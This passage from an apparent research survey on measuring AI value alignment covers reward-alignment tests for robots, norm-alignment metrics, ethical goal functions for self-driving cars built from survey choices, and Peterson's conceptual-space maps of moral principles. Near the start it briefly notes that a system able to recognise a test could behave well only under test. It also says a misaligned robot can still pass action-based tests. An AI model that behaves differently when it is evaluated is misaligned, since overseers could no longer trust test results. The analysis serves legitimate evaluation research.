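| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Yes |
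| Preferences between trajectories | Few, since each random question narrows the possible weights sharply | Yes, if the questions cover all the inequalities |
| Actions in particular states | No finite number is enough | No |

Assuming that a robot is rational does not by itself rule out any behaviour, because anything is optimal for a robot that values all states equally. But the assumption links the robot's behaviour to its rewards, which lets the tester predict from a few answers what the robot will do elsewhere. The prediction may fail if a system can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that when a system can do this, good behaviour in a finite test shows only that it belongs to a class of systems that behave well under test.

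Testers can often see only what a system does, so questions about actions are the most widely applicable, but they also give the weakest evidence. A robot that moves at random in four directions, only one of them right, has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering ten questions correctly. More questions reduce that chance but never eliminate it. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the most informative states. These work even if the robot is not perfectly rational, but a misaligned robot can still pass.

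In randomly generated grid worlds, tests using weights or preferences classified every robot correctly, as the theory predicts. The best rule of thumb for tests using actions was nearly perfect. The simplest rule, which picks states where the choice of action matters most, needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function became no more complex.

A driving simulation was closer to a realistic case because the tester had to infer the human's reward function from preferences between trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one used only six of the original 100 questions. But Brown and colleagues counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human's on all the relevant questions from a list of over 1,000. The result therefore shows that a short test can predict the outcome of a long one.

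They also ran a pilot with real human preferences, using their own. They labelled a reward function as aligned if the driving it produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it neglects states that reasonable driving rarely reaches. The best accuracy was 72%, on a set of reward functions chosen so that guessing would score about 50%. They left a full user study to future work.

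The paper proves that two specially built environments can be enough to verify ε-value alignment across all MDPs with the same states and human reward function. In each state, the robot can stay put or gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the human gives a state 0.6, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1. To pass, the robot must stay when the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, and gamble when the chance is 65%. Passing puts the robot's own reward for the state within 0.05 of the human's. This permitted gap, ε(1 − γ)/2, is small enough that the differences can't add up to more than ε over time. But the tester must know the human's reward for every state and see the robot's whole policy in both environments, which may mean checking thousands of choices in each.

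### Work since 2021

Later theory has made a general test look less likely. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises recent proofs about checking whether an alignment property holds for every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, so no known method solves all cases quickly. It is undecidable for systems that can run any program, so no method can solve all cases. These are worst-case results, and restricted systems may still be easy to check.

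*STARC* (2023) improves the comparison of reward functions by defining distances that are zero exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that a policy optimised for one function can't do very badly under the other, while a large distance guarantees that some policy optimised for one could. This accounts for reward functions that assign very different numbers but produce the same behaviour, though it still requires a human reward function to compare with.

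*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) needs only a person's ranking of trajectories, which it compares with a reward function's ranking. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants who saw the resulting score chose the better reward function 93% of the time, against 65% for those who saw only the reward functions. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, uses a simpler check that needs no reward function, measuring how far a robot's path strays from one that a person demonstrated. This works when there is a single intended path, but a robot could score worse for taking a different route that the person would like just as much.

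Trinh and colleagues had the robot estimate its own shortfall. It watches a person's demonstrations, infers which reward functions could explain them, and asks for more until it is 95% confident that its shortfall is below a threshold. Eleven people recruited on a university campus rated how well the robot's final policy matched what they intended, and the average was 4.31 out of 5 in a grid world and 4.15 in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules scored between 3.00 and 4.00, but the differences were not statistically significant. The clearer benefit was that the robot needed fewer demonstrations.

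Even in these simple tasks, 14% of the grid-world demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones were suboptimal under the reward function the participant was supposed to follow. People's actions are therefore an imperfect record of their values, even when they know the exact goal. The tasks also involved no moral judgements, so the study tests whether a robot can learn a person's intentions, not whether the measure captures how wrong an action is.

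### Norms and changes in preference

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) assess norms, which are rules, such as a tax, that govern behaviour or change its results. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles out their proposal because it specifies how to calculate the degree to which a norm promotes a value, a step that similar work usually skips.

They represent a value, such as equality or security, as a person's preferences between states. Prfᵥ(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 for how much that person prefers s′ to s with respect to value v. It is positive if s′ is better, negative if it is worse and zero if the two are equally good. The alignment of norm n with value v is then the average preference change per step, over all the paths that the world could take under the norm:

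Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prfᵥ(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) / Σₚ length(p).

Here p is a path, and sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are successive states on it. Subtracting one norm's score from another's shows which norm is better aligned.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. The three norms are no tax, a progressive tax (3 on a gain of 6, and 5 on a gain of 9) and a flat tax of one third. One way to define inequality is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total. The preference change at each step is then the amount by which inequality falls.

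Suppose both players have cooperated once, so they have equal totals. In the next round the first player cooperates, while the second may cooperate or defect.

| Norm | Totals now | If the second cooperates | If the second defects | Alignment with equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 12, 12 (inequality 0) | 6, 15 (inequality 0.60) | −0.30 |
| Progressive tax | 3, 3 | 6, 6 (inequality 0) | 3, 7 (inequality 0.57) | −0.29 |
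| Flat tax | 4, 4 | 8, 8 (inequality 0) | 4, 10 (inequality 0.60) | −0.30 |

The progressive tax comes out slightly ahead and the other two tie. Sierra and colleagues got the same order when they simulated 20,000 random ten-round games in which one player had a fixed strategy. But the result depends on what "equality" means. They tried three other definitions. Under the two that also take the player's own gain into account, the norms usually tied. Under the third, which counts only that gain, no tax came first when that player always cooperated.

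In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate Sierra and colleagues' proposal in terms of MDPs. They also change the formula, without discussing it, by averaging the steps within each path and then averaging the paths, which gives the steps of short paths more weight. If one path has a single step of −0.6 and another has three steps of 0, Sierra and colleagues' formula gives −0.15 and Barez and Torr's gives −0.30.

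Their own example is a car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Always driving slowly keeps it safe and scores 0. Driving fast when safe can make it unsafe (−0.2) and then cause an accident (−0.4). They give this norm an average of about −0.22 over four possible paths, which they don't list. The example includes probabilities for the car's movements, but the formula ignores these and treats all paths as equally likely, so a one-in-a-million crash counts as much as an ordinary journey. Sierra and colleagues make a similar simplifying assumption and suggest weighting paths by their probability instead.

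This measure treats a moral violation as a move to a less preferred state, and its severity is the size of the drop. It scores the norm, so a tax can get a lower score because a player defected. The measure counts only changes between states, so lasting harm is hard to detect. If the car goes from safe to unsafe to an accident, the average is −0.3. If it then stays wrecked for another 58 steps, the average rises to −0.01 because those steps add no further drop. An MDP with a negative reward for accidents would count the harm at every step, as it does in the example of the resident on the floor.

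Temporary harm can cancel out of the total preference change. In the untaxed game, if the players have 6 each and the second defects while the first cooperates, inequality rises from zero to 0.6. If they swap roles in the next round, both end up with 15 and inequality returns to zero. The total preference change is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, the same as if both had cooperated throughout. This happens whenever each preference change is the difference between the scores of the states before and after it, because the total then depends only on the first and last states.

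Both approaches need someone to supply numbers for how good states are before measurement starts. Brown and colleagues use a reward function, which they can estimate from preferences. Sierra and colleagues need a preference score for every step and every value, and for groups they suggest averaging people's scores, which assumes that a score of 0.4 means the same to everyone.

Sierra and colleagues tested their measure only in simulation, and Barez and Torr say that theirs "has yet to undergo empirical validation". Researchers have since tried to learn the numbers from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring both what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it, and tests the method on simulated firefighters and simulated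 drivers choosing routes.

An earlier paper by much the same team, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used data from real people to model how travellers choose between train routes. The method estimates a shared meaning for each value, then sorts people into groups that weigh the values differently. It is scored by how often a group's weights reproduce its members' choices. This is a match rate for preferences rather than ethical judgements, because choosing a train is rarely a moral decision.

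## Estimating moral weights from people's choices: automated vehicles

Researchers can infer moral weights from people's choices, much as they infer what travellers value from the trains they choose. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked people what a self-driving car should do when every option has some drawback, and used the answers to estimate how much each feature of the situation counted. The result, which they call an Ethical Goal Function, gives every driving option a utility, and the car is meant to take the option with the highest utility. The researchers still decide which features can count, but nobody has to specify beforehand how bad a death or a traffic offence is.

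### From choices to weights

A discrete choice model infers the weights behind people's choices between options. Gros and colleagues used a common type, the multinomial logit model. The utility of option i, written Vᵢ, is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that someone chooses it is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the options on offer. With two options, only the difference in utility matters. Equal utilities give each option a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the better option 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Estimation runs this backwards, as software searches for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. In the simplest case, if two options differ in one feature and 80 people in 100 prefer the first, the difference in weight is ln(80/20), or 1.39.

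The table applies the weights that Gros and colleagues estimated to one of their own scenarios.

| Feature | Option 1 | Weight | Option 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Minor injury | −0.03 | Minor injury | −0.03 |
| Psychological harm | Low distress | −0.19 | Low distress | −0.19 |
| Harmed person's responsibility for the danger | Victim of outside factors | −0.91 | Not responsible | −0.72 |
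| Harmed person's age | 80 or over | −0.48 | 20–49 | −0.63 |
| Legality of the car's action | Minor infraction | −0.58 | Severe violation | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | High | −1.00 | Minimal | −0.34 |
| Total | | −3.19 | | −2.90 |

Option 2 leads by 0.29, so the model predicts that about 57% of people would choose it (1/(1 + exp(−0.29)) ≈ 0.57). Participants could also decline to choose. With that possibility and a small adjustment for the order of the options included, the model predicts that 38% would choose option 1, 57% option 2 and 5% neither.

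### Agent, act and patient

The features come from augmented utilitarianism, a framework from Aliman and Kester's *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Classical utilitarianism judges an act by its outcome, so its utility function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. Aliman and Kester argue that an AI system could maximise such a function in ways that people would find appalling. If the goal were to make everyone flourish, the system might secretly kill people until the few who remained all flourished. The final state would score well because the function does not include how the world got there or how people feel about it now.

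In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester therefore propose assigning utility to the whole change from one state to another. They write this as Uₓ(s, a, s′), the value that person x places on moving from state s to state s′ through act a. They base this form on dyadic morality, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's psychological theory that people judge an act more immoral the more they perceive an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (the one who suffers it). Aliman and Kester connect the agent with virtue ethics, the act with deontology and the outcome with consequentialism, and add the person making the judgement as a fourth element. They call the framework non-normative because it takes a society's goals as given and doesn't try to establish which goals are right.

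Gros (2024) applied the framework to automated vehicles, arguing that people can inspect and correct an explicit goal function more easily than values hidden in a neural network. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) set out to choose the features for such a function. They adapted ten attributes from biomedical ethics principles for deciding who should receive scarce treatment, then asked 100 people on a university campus to rate the relevance of each from 1 to 5 in a series of traffic scenarios. In one, a car's brakes fail as a cashier and a lawyer are crossing the road. Each critical scenario like this one, where harm was highly probable, had a non-critical counterpart.

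Physical harm scored highest in both kinds of scenario, with 4.61 in critical ones, where lives were at stake, and 3.91 in non-critical ones. Social status scored lowest in both. Damage to the car scored 3.80 in non-critical scenarios and 2.01 in critical ones. The researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency after participants suggested further attributes. The study improved on the Moral Machine, a much larger online survey of crash dilemmas, by identifying the reasons behind people's judgements. The Moral Machine could not show whether people spare children because they are vulnerable or because they have lived fewer years.

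The choice experiment used environmental harm and five of the original attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the harmed person's responsibility, legality and "fair innings" (the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain length of life). Gros and colleagues say that earlier participants consistently ranked these five as most relevant. But the five don't include perceived vulnerability, which covers features such as disability and came third in both kinds of scenario in the 100-person study.

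The final list also covers only part of the theory. Under the researchers' own classification, five of the six attributes concern the patient, one concerns the act and none concerns the agent. They had in any case come to use "agent" to mean costs to the car, such as delay or damage, rather than intentions. The function also ignores differences between the people judging, since it uses one set of weights for everybody.

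### The choice experiment

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two after attention checks. About 80% of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. Each answered 24 of 30 scenarios, laid out as text tables like the one above. Both options involved severe injury or death in the 12 critical scenarios, and minor injury or none in the 18 non-critical ones.

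No scenario offered a choice between an option with severe injury or death and one without, because the researchers expected people to avoid the severe harm and ignore everything else. They built this expectation into the function as a rule. If only one option involves severe injury or death, the car takes the other, whatever the other features are. Otherwise it compares utilities, using separate weights for critical and non-critical scenarios. The rule is based on a pilot study with ten people, and the main experiment could not test it.

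The next table gives the change in utility between the mildest and the worst level of each feature, calculated from the published weights.

| Change in the feature | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: severe injury to death (critical), none to minor injury (non-critical) | −1.15 | −1.12 |
| Psychological harm: moderate distress (critical) or none (non-critical) to severe trauma | −0.55 | −2.01 |
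| Responsibility: fully responsible to victim of outside factors | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| Age: 80 or over to child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legality: fully legal to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Environmental harm: minimal to high | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Only these differences affect the choice between two driving options, because each option has some level of every feature. For example, the published weight for severe injury is +0.45, which means that participants preferred severe injuries to deaths (−0.70), not that they liked severe injuries.

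A difference in severity therefore appears as a difference in weight. In non-critical scenarios, going from no distress to severe trauma counts about twice as much as going from a legal action to a severe violation. Comparing the two columns is riskier, because the weights also reflect how consistently people chose. If the share of people who preferred an option rose from 80% to 90%, the difference in weight would rise from 1.39 to 2.20, even if each person who preferred it cared no more about the feature. Gros and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, but participants may just have answered those scenarios more consistently.

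Some of the weights have implausible consequences. Suppose a car can either run a red light and severely injure someone, or obey the law and kill them, with everything else equal. The first option has a utility of 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42 and the second has −0.70, so the function selects the option that kills. The priority rule doesn't prevent this, because it puts severe injury and death in the same group. Yet every participant said physical harm should always count, while 13% said legality should always count and 21% said it never should.

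Imprecise estimates are the more likely explanation. In critical scenarios, a minor infraction has a worse weight than a moderate one, and harming someone aged 20 to 49 has a worse weight than harming a child. Both age weights have standard errors above 0.6. Many estimates were also strongly correlated, including 30 pairs above 0.8 in the non-critical model. A correlation between two estimated weights mainly shows that the data cannot separate them well, though Gros and colleagues interpret some of these correlations as links in people's moral thinking, for instance between severe trauma and the victim's responsibility.

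### How well the function predicts choices

To test the predictions, Gros and colleagues simplified each model to about 14 weights. They fitted the models to four fifths of the choices and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two driving options, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sizes of the five test sets imply that the researchers divided up individual choices, not people or scenarios. The models had therefore already been fitted to other answers from the same people and to the same 30 scenarios, so this is a weak test of how well they would predict choices in a new dilemma.

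The study also reports a strong fit, with a rho-squared of 0.43 for critical scenarios and 0.46 for non-critical ones. This statistic is zero for a baseline model and rises towards 1 as the observed choices become more probable under the fitted model. The figures appear to be calculated against a baseline in which participants were equally likely to choose option 1, option 2 or neither. But participants chose "neither" only 3.4% of the time. A model that used only this fact, and treated options 1 and 2 as equally likely, would score about 0.25.

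An accuracy of 63.8% is better than it may seem, because the function matches a participant's choice about as often as another participant does. Agreement among participants, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two driving options were about equally popular overall, two participants would agree by chance half the time, so an alpha of 0.29 means they agreed in about 50% + 0.29 × 50% = 64.5% of cases.

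The same figure limits how many choices any such function could match. If the same share p of people choose the more popular option in every scenario, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.645 gives p = 0.77. A function that gives everyone the same answer could therefore match at most about 77% of choices.

If somebody used the function to score a car, a moral violation would be a choice with a lower utility than an available alternative, and its severity would be the difference in utility. Taking option 1 in the first table would be a violation with a severity of 0.29. Gros and colleagues intend the function to steer the car, not to score it, but both uses depend on agreement with this group's average stated choices. A car with a perfect score would still choose differently from individual participants in more than a third of their choices.

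### What averaging hides

Suppose that 80 people in 100 would always spare the younger of two pedestrians, and the other 20 think age should never matter but in this case always choose the older one for some other reason. The estimated difference in weight is 1.39. It would be the same if all 100 people each chose the younger pedestrian 80% of the time. The weight therefore doesn't show that a fifth of the first population consistently reject the result. The function also turns a predicted split of 57% to 43% into the same decision every time, as a model that always repeats the majority's verdict would.

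The follow-up questions showed some of this disagreement. For environmental harm, 9% of participants said it should always count and 23% said it should never count. For fair innings, the figures were 10% and 12%. Many participants were uneasy about using age at all, although their choices gave it substantial weight. Nobody in the sample was over 54, so it left out the people whom a weight favouring the young would disadvantage most.

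Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their function represents only the central tendency of their sample. They suggest models that estimate how weights vary between people, or that find groups with similar priorities and give each group its own function. Aliman and Kester's original proposal kept individuals separate. Each person would distribute weights adding up to one across an agreed set of measurable features, and society's function would be the sum of these individual functions. This would record who disagrees, but a large enough majority could still outvote everyone else. Neither proposal settles whether some minority objections, such as to the use of age, should limit what the majority can choose.

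### Revising the weights

Moral judgements change, so Aliman and Kester propose updating the goal function at regular intervals, much as democracies hold elections. Gros and colleagues describe a more detailed process, the Socio-Technological Feedback (SOTEF) Loop, which has four connected parts:

- Governance sets legal and moral limits.
- Design turns society's preferences into rules for the car.
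- Development builds the system and checks it against those rules.
- Operation adapts it to actual use and sends what people learn back to the other three.

The researchers plan to begin by showing people simulated decisions made with the current weights, along with the reasons for those decisions. If participants repeatedly rejected decisions about legality, for example, the researchers might change the formula so that the importance of a traffic offence depends on how badly someone is hurt. This would be a stronger test than predicting more survey answers, because people would judge the function's decisions directly. It could expose the function's choice of a death over a red-light violation. The study proposes this process but does not report revising the weights in response to such feedback.

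Revision also makes scores harder to compare over time. A car that behaved identically in two different years could receive different scores because the weights had changed. Agreement could also rise because people had grown used to what the cars do. Aliman and Kester would welcome some convergence, as they suggest that a society organised around well-being might come to have more similar moral judgements. For a measure of value alignment, though, it matters whether agreement rose because the system changed or because people did. Scoring each new version of the system against both the old and new weights would help to separate the two.

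Someone also has to choose the judges. In the 100-person study, Gros and colleagues say that a moral authority, typically a governing or legislative body, should appoint these "experiencers" to represent society. That body would then influence the weights through whom it appointed.

### From survey answers to real driving

*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) found that people's answers differed depending on how a scenario was presented. The researchers showed traffic scenarios to 103 students as simple drawings and to another 101 as 3D animations, and asked both groups to rate the relevance of each attribute. In non-critical scenarios, students who saw drawings rated damage to the car at 3.81, while those who saw animations rated it at about 3.1. In critical scenarios, the ratings for a pedestrian's responsibility were 3.12 with drawings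 and 3.55 with animations. The cause of these differences is uncertain, because the researchers tested the groups about a year apart and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, movement and detail.

The animations also made harmless situations look more dangerous. Participants recognised non-critical scenarios as such 60% of the time with drawings and 50% with animations. This matters because the goal function uses different weights for critical and non-critical scenarios. The choice experiment used neither drawings nor animations, and some of its participants said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation. Others said they might answer differently a second time. The questionnaire repeated one scenario, but the study doesn't report how often people gave the same answer both times.

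A car on the road would also know less than the survey's participants did. Participants knew how old the person was, who was to blame and whether the person would suffer lasting trauma. A car would have to estimate all this within moments. Every outcome in the survey was also certain, whereas a driver usually chooses between small risks. Gros and colleagues recognise that a car would need thresholds of probability and severity to decide when a situation is critical, and that misclassifying situations could lead to ethically inconsistent decisions.

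Most moral decisions in traffic happen outside emergencies. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point to ordinary situations in which people's interests conflict and no option is clearly best. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) describes another technique for studying moral decisions in driving, which researchers tested on philosophers. The philosophers' answers can't establish what the wider public would think of a car's behaviour, though philosophers may be good at finding faults in a scenario.

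The 63.8% accuracy is evidence that the six features partly capture a pattern in the students' answers. It is weak evidence of how the same students would judge a manoeuvre they had watched, and weaker evidence of how other road users would. Gros (2026) includes the choice experiment in a dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, and presents it as demonstrating that the function could feasibly form part of a real-time driving system. But the experiment involved no vehicle, and Gros and colleagues call it crucial to check the function against real behaviour or realistic simulations. One direct check would be to show people recordings of ordinary and dangerous manoeuvres, ask which manoeuvre the car should have chosen and how bad the alternatives were, and compare their answers with utilities calculated beforehand.

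## Moral principles as regions in a conceptual space

Gros and colleagues had to choose the features of a traffic scenario before they could estimate how much each one counted. The philosopher Martin Peterson instead starts from judgements of how morally similar two whole cases are, which require no list of features. He uses many such judgements to draw a map on which similar cases lie close together, and a case's position on the map determines which moral principle applies to it. If researchers can map the same cases from a system's judgements, they can compare that map with one made from people's judgements.

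### Concepts as regions

The method builds on the theory of conceptual spaces, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed to explain how people form and use concepts. A conceptual space is a geometric space in which nearness stands for similarity and each concept is a region. Colour is the usual example. As Verheyen and Peterson (2020) explain in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, people see light blue and ice blue as more alike than ice blue and mahogany red. Arranging all colours by similarity produces a cone-shaped space whose three dimensions are hue, lightness and chroma (roughly, how vivid a colour is). Each shade is a point, and "blue" is a region that contains navy, azure and ice blue.

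To find where one concept ends and another begins, it is enough to have a typical case of each, known as a prototype. Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, describe the common procedure, which is to locate the prototypes in the space and then assign every point to the nearest one. The result is a Voronoi tessellation. The border between blue and green, for example, runs through the shades that are equally close to typical blue and typical green. In symbols, point x belongs to the region of prototype p if

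d(x, p) ≤ d(x, q) for every other prototype q,

where d is usually the ordinary straight-line distance. This would explain why children learn new concepts so quickly. A child who has never seen a penguin can classify it as a bird because it resembles crows more than it resembles typical fish, and the child needs no definition of "bird".

With one prototype per concept, every region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. For example, if two shades are blue, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors regards convexity as a mark of natural concepts. Convexity is a substantial assumption in ethics, because it implies that if cost-benefit analysis is the right way to settle two cases, it is also right for every case between them.

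### Drawing the map

Researchers know the dimensions of colour in advance but have no agreed list for moral similarity, so Peterson works backwards from people's ratings. In *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morality"; Peterson, 2017), he describes asking 583 students at Texas A&M University to compare ten cases in the ethics of technology, two at a time, on a scale from 0 (fully alike) to 7 (no moral similarity at all). Two of the 45 possible pairs have no data. Between 30 and 52 students rated each of the others, and the average ratings ranged from 0.9 for the most similar pair to 4.8 for the least similar.

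Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. Peterson compares it to measuring the distances between ten cities along the curved surface of the Earth and then drawing the cities on flat paper. Some distortion is unavoidable, so the technique positions the points to minimize the total error.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of cases X and Y as 3, Y and Z as 4, and X and Z as 5. On a flat map the three cases form a right-angled triangle with exactly these sides. On a single line they can't fit, because if Y lies between X and Z, the distance from X to Z has to be 3 + 4 = 7. The best compromise, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, puts X and Y 2.33 apart, Y and Z 3.33 apart, and X and Z 5.67 apart. Every distance is then wrong by 0.67. A standard summary of the misfit, called stress, is

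stress = √(Σ (rated dissimilarity − map distance)² / Σ (map distance)²),

which is about 0.17 here and zero on the flat map.

More dimensions reduce the stress but make the map harder to read, so Peterson uses two or three. Nine dimensions are always enough to represent ten cases exactly, provided that the ratings can be straight-line distances at all, although Peterson says that it could take as many as 44.

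*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that using spatial maps for similarity has been controversial in cognitive science, because the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgements break the basic rules of distance. One of these rules is that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. One set of ratings in Peterson's table breaks this rule. Students rated cases 5 and 7 as nearly the same, with a dissimilarity of 0.9, and gave cases 5 and 8 a dissimilarity of 2.5. On any map, cases 7 and 8 can then be at most 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 apart, but students rated them 4.4 apart on average. At least 30 students rated each pair, so chance would seldom produce so large a gap, though the table may contain a misprint.

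Careful people could easily judge similarity by different features for different pairs of cases. One case may resemble a second because both involve deception, and the second may resemble a third because both involve danger to children, while the first and third have nothing in common. A map has to shorten or stretch some of the distances between these cases to fit them together.

Verheyen and Peterson use a more flexible version of the technique, called interval scaling. It looks for map distances that match a linear transformation of the ratings, so the software may add a constant to all of them. Adding 1 to every number in Peterson's table would be just enough to remove the violation, since 5.4 equals 1.9 + 3.5. But the least similar pair would then go from being about five times as far apart as the most similar pair (4.8 against 0.9) to about three times (5.8 against 1.9). People's answers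 therefore support the order of the distances much better than the ratios between them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use distance as a ratio scale of severity.

Maps of this kind also take a lot of work to build, since rating every pair among 100 cases requires 4,950 comparisons. Moullec and Douven add that existing similarity spaces often don't extend to items outside the set used to build them. They propose replacing ratings with ready-made semantic vector spaces, which represent the meanings of words as positions, and find that some of these approximate human similarity judgements cheaply and quickly. The drawback for a measure of value alignment is that a map derived from text no longer directly records what a stated group of people judge.

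### The five principles

Peterson wants to help with applied ethics, where people have to act without knowing which general moral theory is correct. He combines two older approaches. One is casuistry, which compares a new case with familiar ones and follows Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. The other is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's approach to medical ethics, which relies on mid-level principles such as autonomy and justice. These are more specific than a theory such as utilitarianism and more general than a verdict on one case. Critics complain that nobody can say exactly how to weigh such principles against each other. Peterson agrees that talk of "weight" and "balance" quickly becomes vague, and he intends the map to replace it with something measurable.

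He proposes five principles for the ethics of technology. The table defines each principle, following Verheyen and Peterson, and gives one of the cases they chose to represent it.

| Principle | An intervention is morally right only if | Representative case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits minus its costs, for everyone affected, are greater than those of every alternative | Giving priority to the most cost-effective safety improvement in cars |
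| Precautionary | people take reasonable precautions against threats that are uncertain but not negligible | Launching the space shuttle Challenger despite an engineer's unproven warning |
| Sustainability | it does not lead to significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources | Increasing the production of biofuels |
| Autonomy | it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of those affected | Censoring the internet in China |
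| Fairness | it does not lead to unfair inequalities among those affected | Refusing to compensate villagers who live beside a rocket launch pad |

As worded, the cost-benefit principle requires a right option to have a greater net benefit than every alternative. When two options tie for best, neither meets this requirement, so neither would be right. Peterson has elsewhere written "at least as large as", which avoids the problem.

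All five principles are phrased with "only if", so each states a condition that a right act must meet. If every principle applied to every case, almost no act would be right. A speed limit, for example, reduces drivers' freedom, so it would be wrong under the autonomy principle however many lives it saved. The conceptual space avoids this result because each principle applies only to cases in its own region. A speed limit is presumably more like the typical cost-benefit or precautionary cases than like political censorship, and if so, the autonomy principle doesn't apply to it.

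Peterson assigns a case to the principle with the nearest prototype. If prototypes of different principles are equally near, all those principles apply. Classifying a new case doesn't require the map, because people can compare the case with each prototype directly. The map is useful for checking whether those comparisons are consistent with each other, and for measuring how far apart two people, or a person and a machine, place the same case.

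Moral theorists who accept a single principle will object to having five. Verheyen and Peterson reply that a single principle can't explain people's similarity ratings. If everyone judged by Kant's categorical imperative alone, they argue, all the cases that satisfied it would seem completely alike, and completely unlike those that violated it. Actual ratings are more graded. This argument works against a principle that only sorts acts into two categories. But a utilitarian could rate similarity by how much welfare is at stake, or by who gains and who loses, and so give graded ratings while believing in one principle.

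Another objection is that people may interpret the question differently. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who reviewed Peterson's book on the method, argued that one person may judge "moral similarity" by how catastrophic the consequences are and another by how fair they are, so averaging their answers would combine different concepts under one name. Surveys have since tested how much structure people's ratings share. A technique called individual differences scaling can represent such differences geometrically. It gives everyone the same basic map but lets each person stretch or compress its dimensions according to how much they matter to that person. Two people can therefore agree on where every case lies on the shared map and still assign a case to different principles.

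### Where the prototypes come from

Peterson allows two ways of choosing prototypes. The first is to select them before drawing the map, for instance because nearly everyone agrees on which principle applies to them. The Challenger launch qualified as a prototype of the precautionary principle for this reason. The second is to draw the map, find the cases to which most people would apply a given principle, and use the centre of those cases as the prototype. This centre may not match any actual case.

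With the second method, borders can move when researchers add cases. Suppose the precautionary prototype is at 4 on a line and the cost-benefit prototype is at 0, the average of two cases at −1 and 1. The border is halfway between the prototypes, at 2. If researchers add a third cost-benefit case at 1.5, the prototype moves to 0.5 and the border to 2.25. A case at 2.1 is now classified under cost-benefit instead of precaution, although nobody has changed their mind about it. A system's score could change for the same reason. Prototypes fixed in advance avoid this instability, but they give a lot of influence to whoever selects them.

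### Comparing a system's map with people's

Peterson later recommended the geometric method for autonomous systems, partly because engineers could use it without first specifying a utility function. In *How to Measure Value Alignment in AI* (2023), he and Gärdenfors addressed how to measure alignment using conceptual spaces. Peterson was continuing this work in 2025, developing a "scorecard" to compare how closely different AI systems match moral values, according to Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*.

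A system's similarity judgements are easy to obtain if it uses language. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* points out that researchers can prompt a model to rate how similar two things are, just as they would ask a person. Once they have positions for a case from both the system and people, they can check whether the two fall in the same region or measure how far apart they are.

These comparisons can give different answers, as an invented example, not taken from Peterson and Gärdenfors, shows. The prototypes are cost-benefit at (0, 0), precaution at (4, 0) and autonomy at (2, 3), and people and the system each place two cases.

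| | People's position | System's position | Displacement | People's principle | System's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 1 | Cost-benefit | Precaution |
| Second case | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | 1 | Cost-benefit | Cost-benefit |

People place the first case 1.5 from the cost-benefit prototype and 2.5 from the precautionary one. The system reverses these distances, so the nearest prototype changes. The system also moves the second case, to (0, 1.5), but that point is still closer to cost-benefit (1.5) than to autonomy (2.5). Both displacements are 1, so a score based on displacement would treat the two errors as equal, while a score based on regions would count only the first as an error and give 50%.

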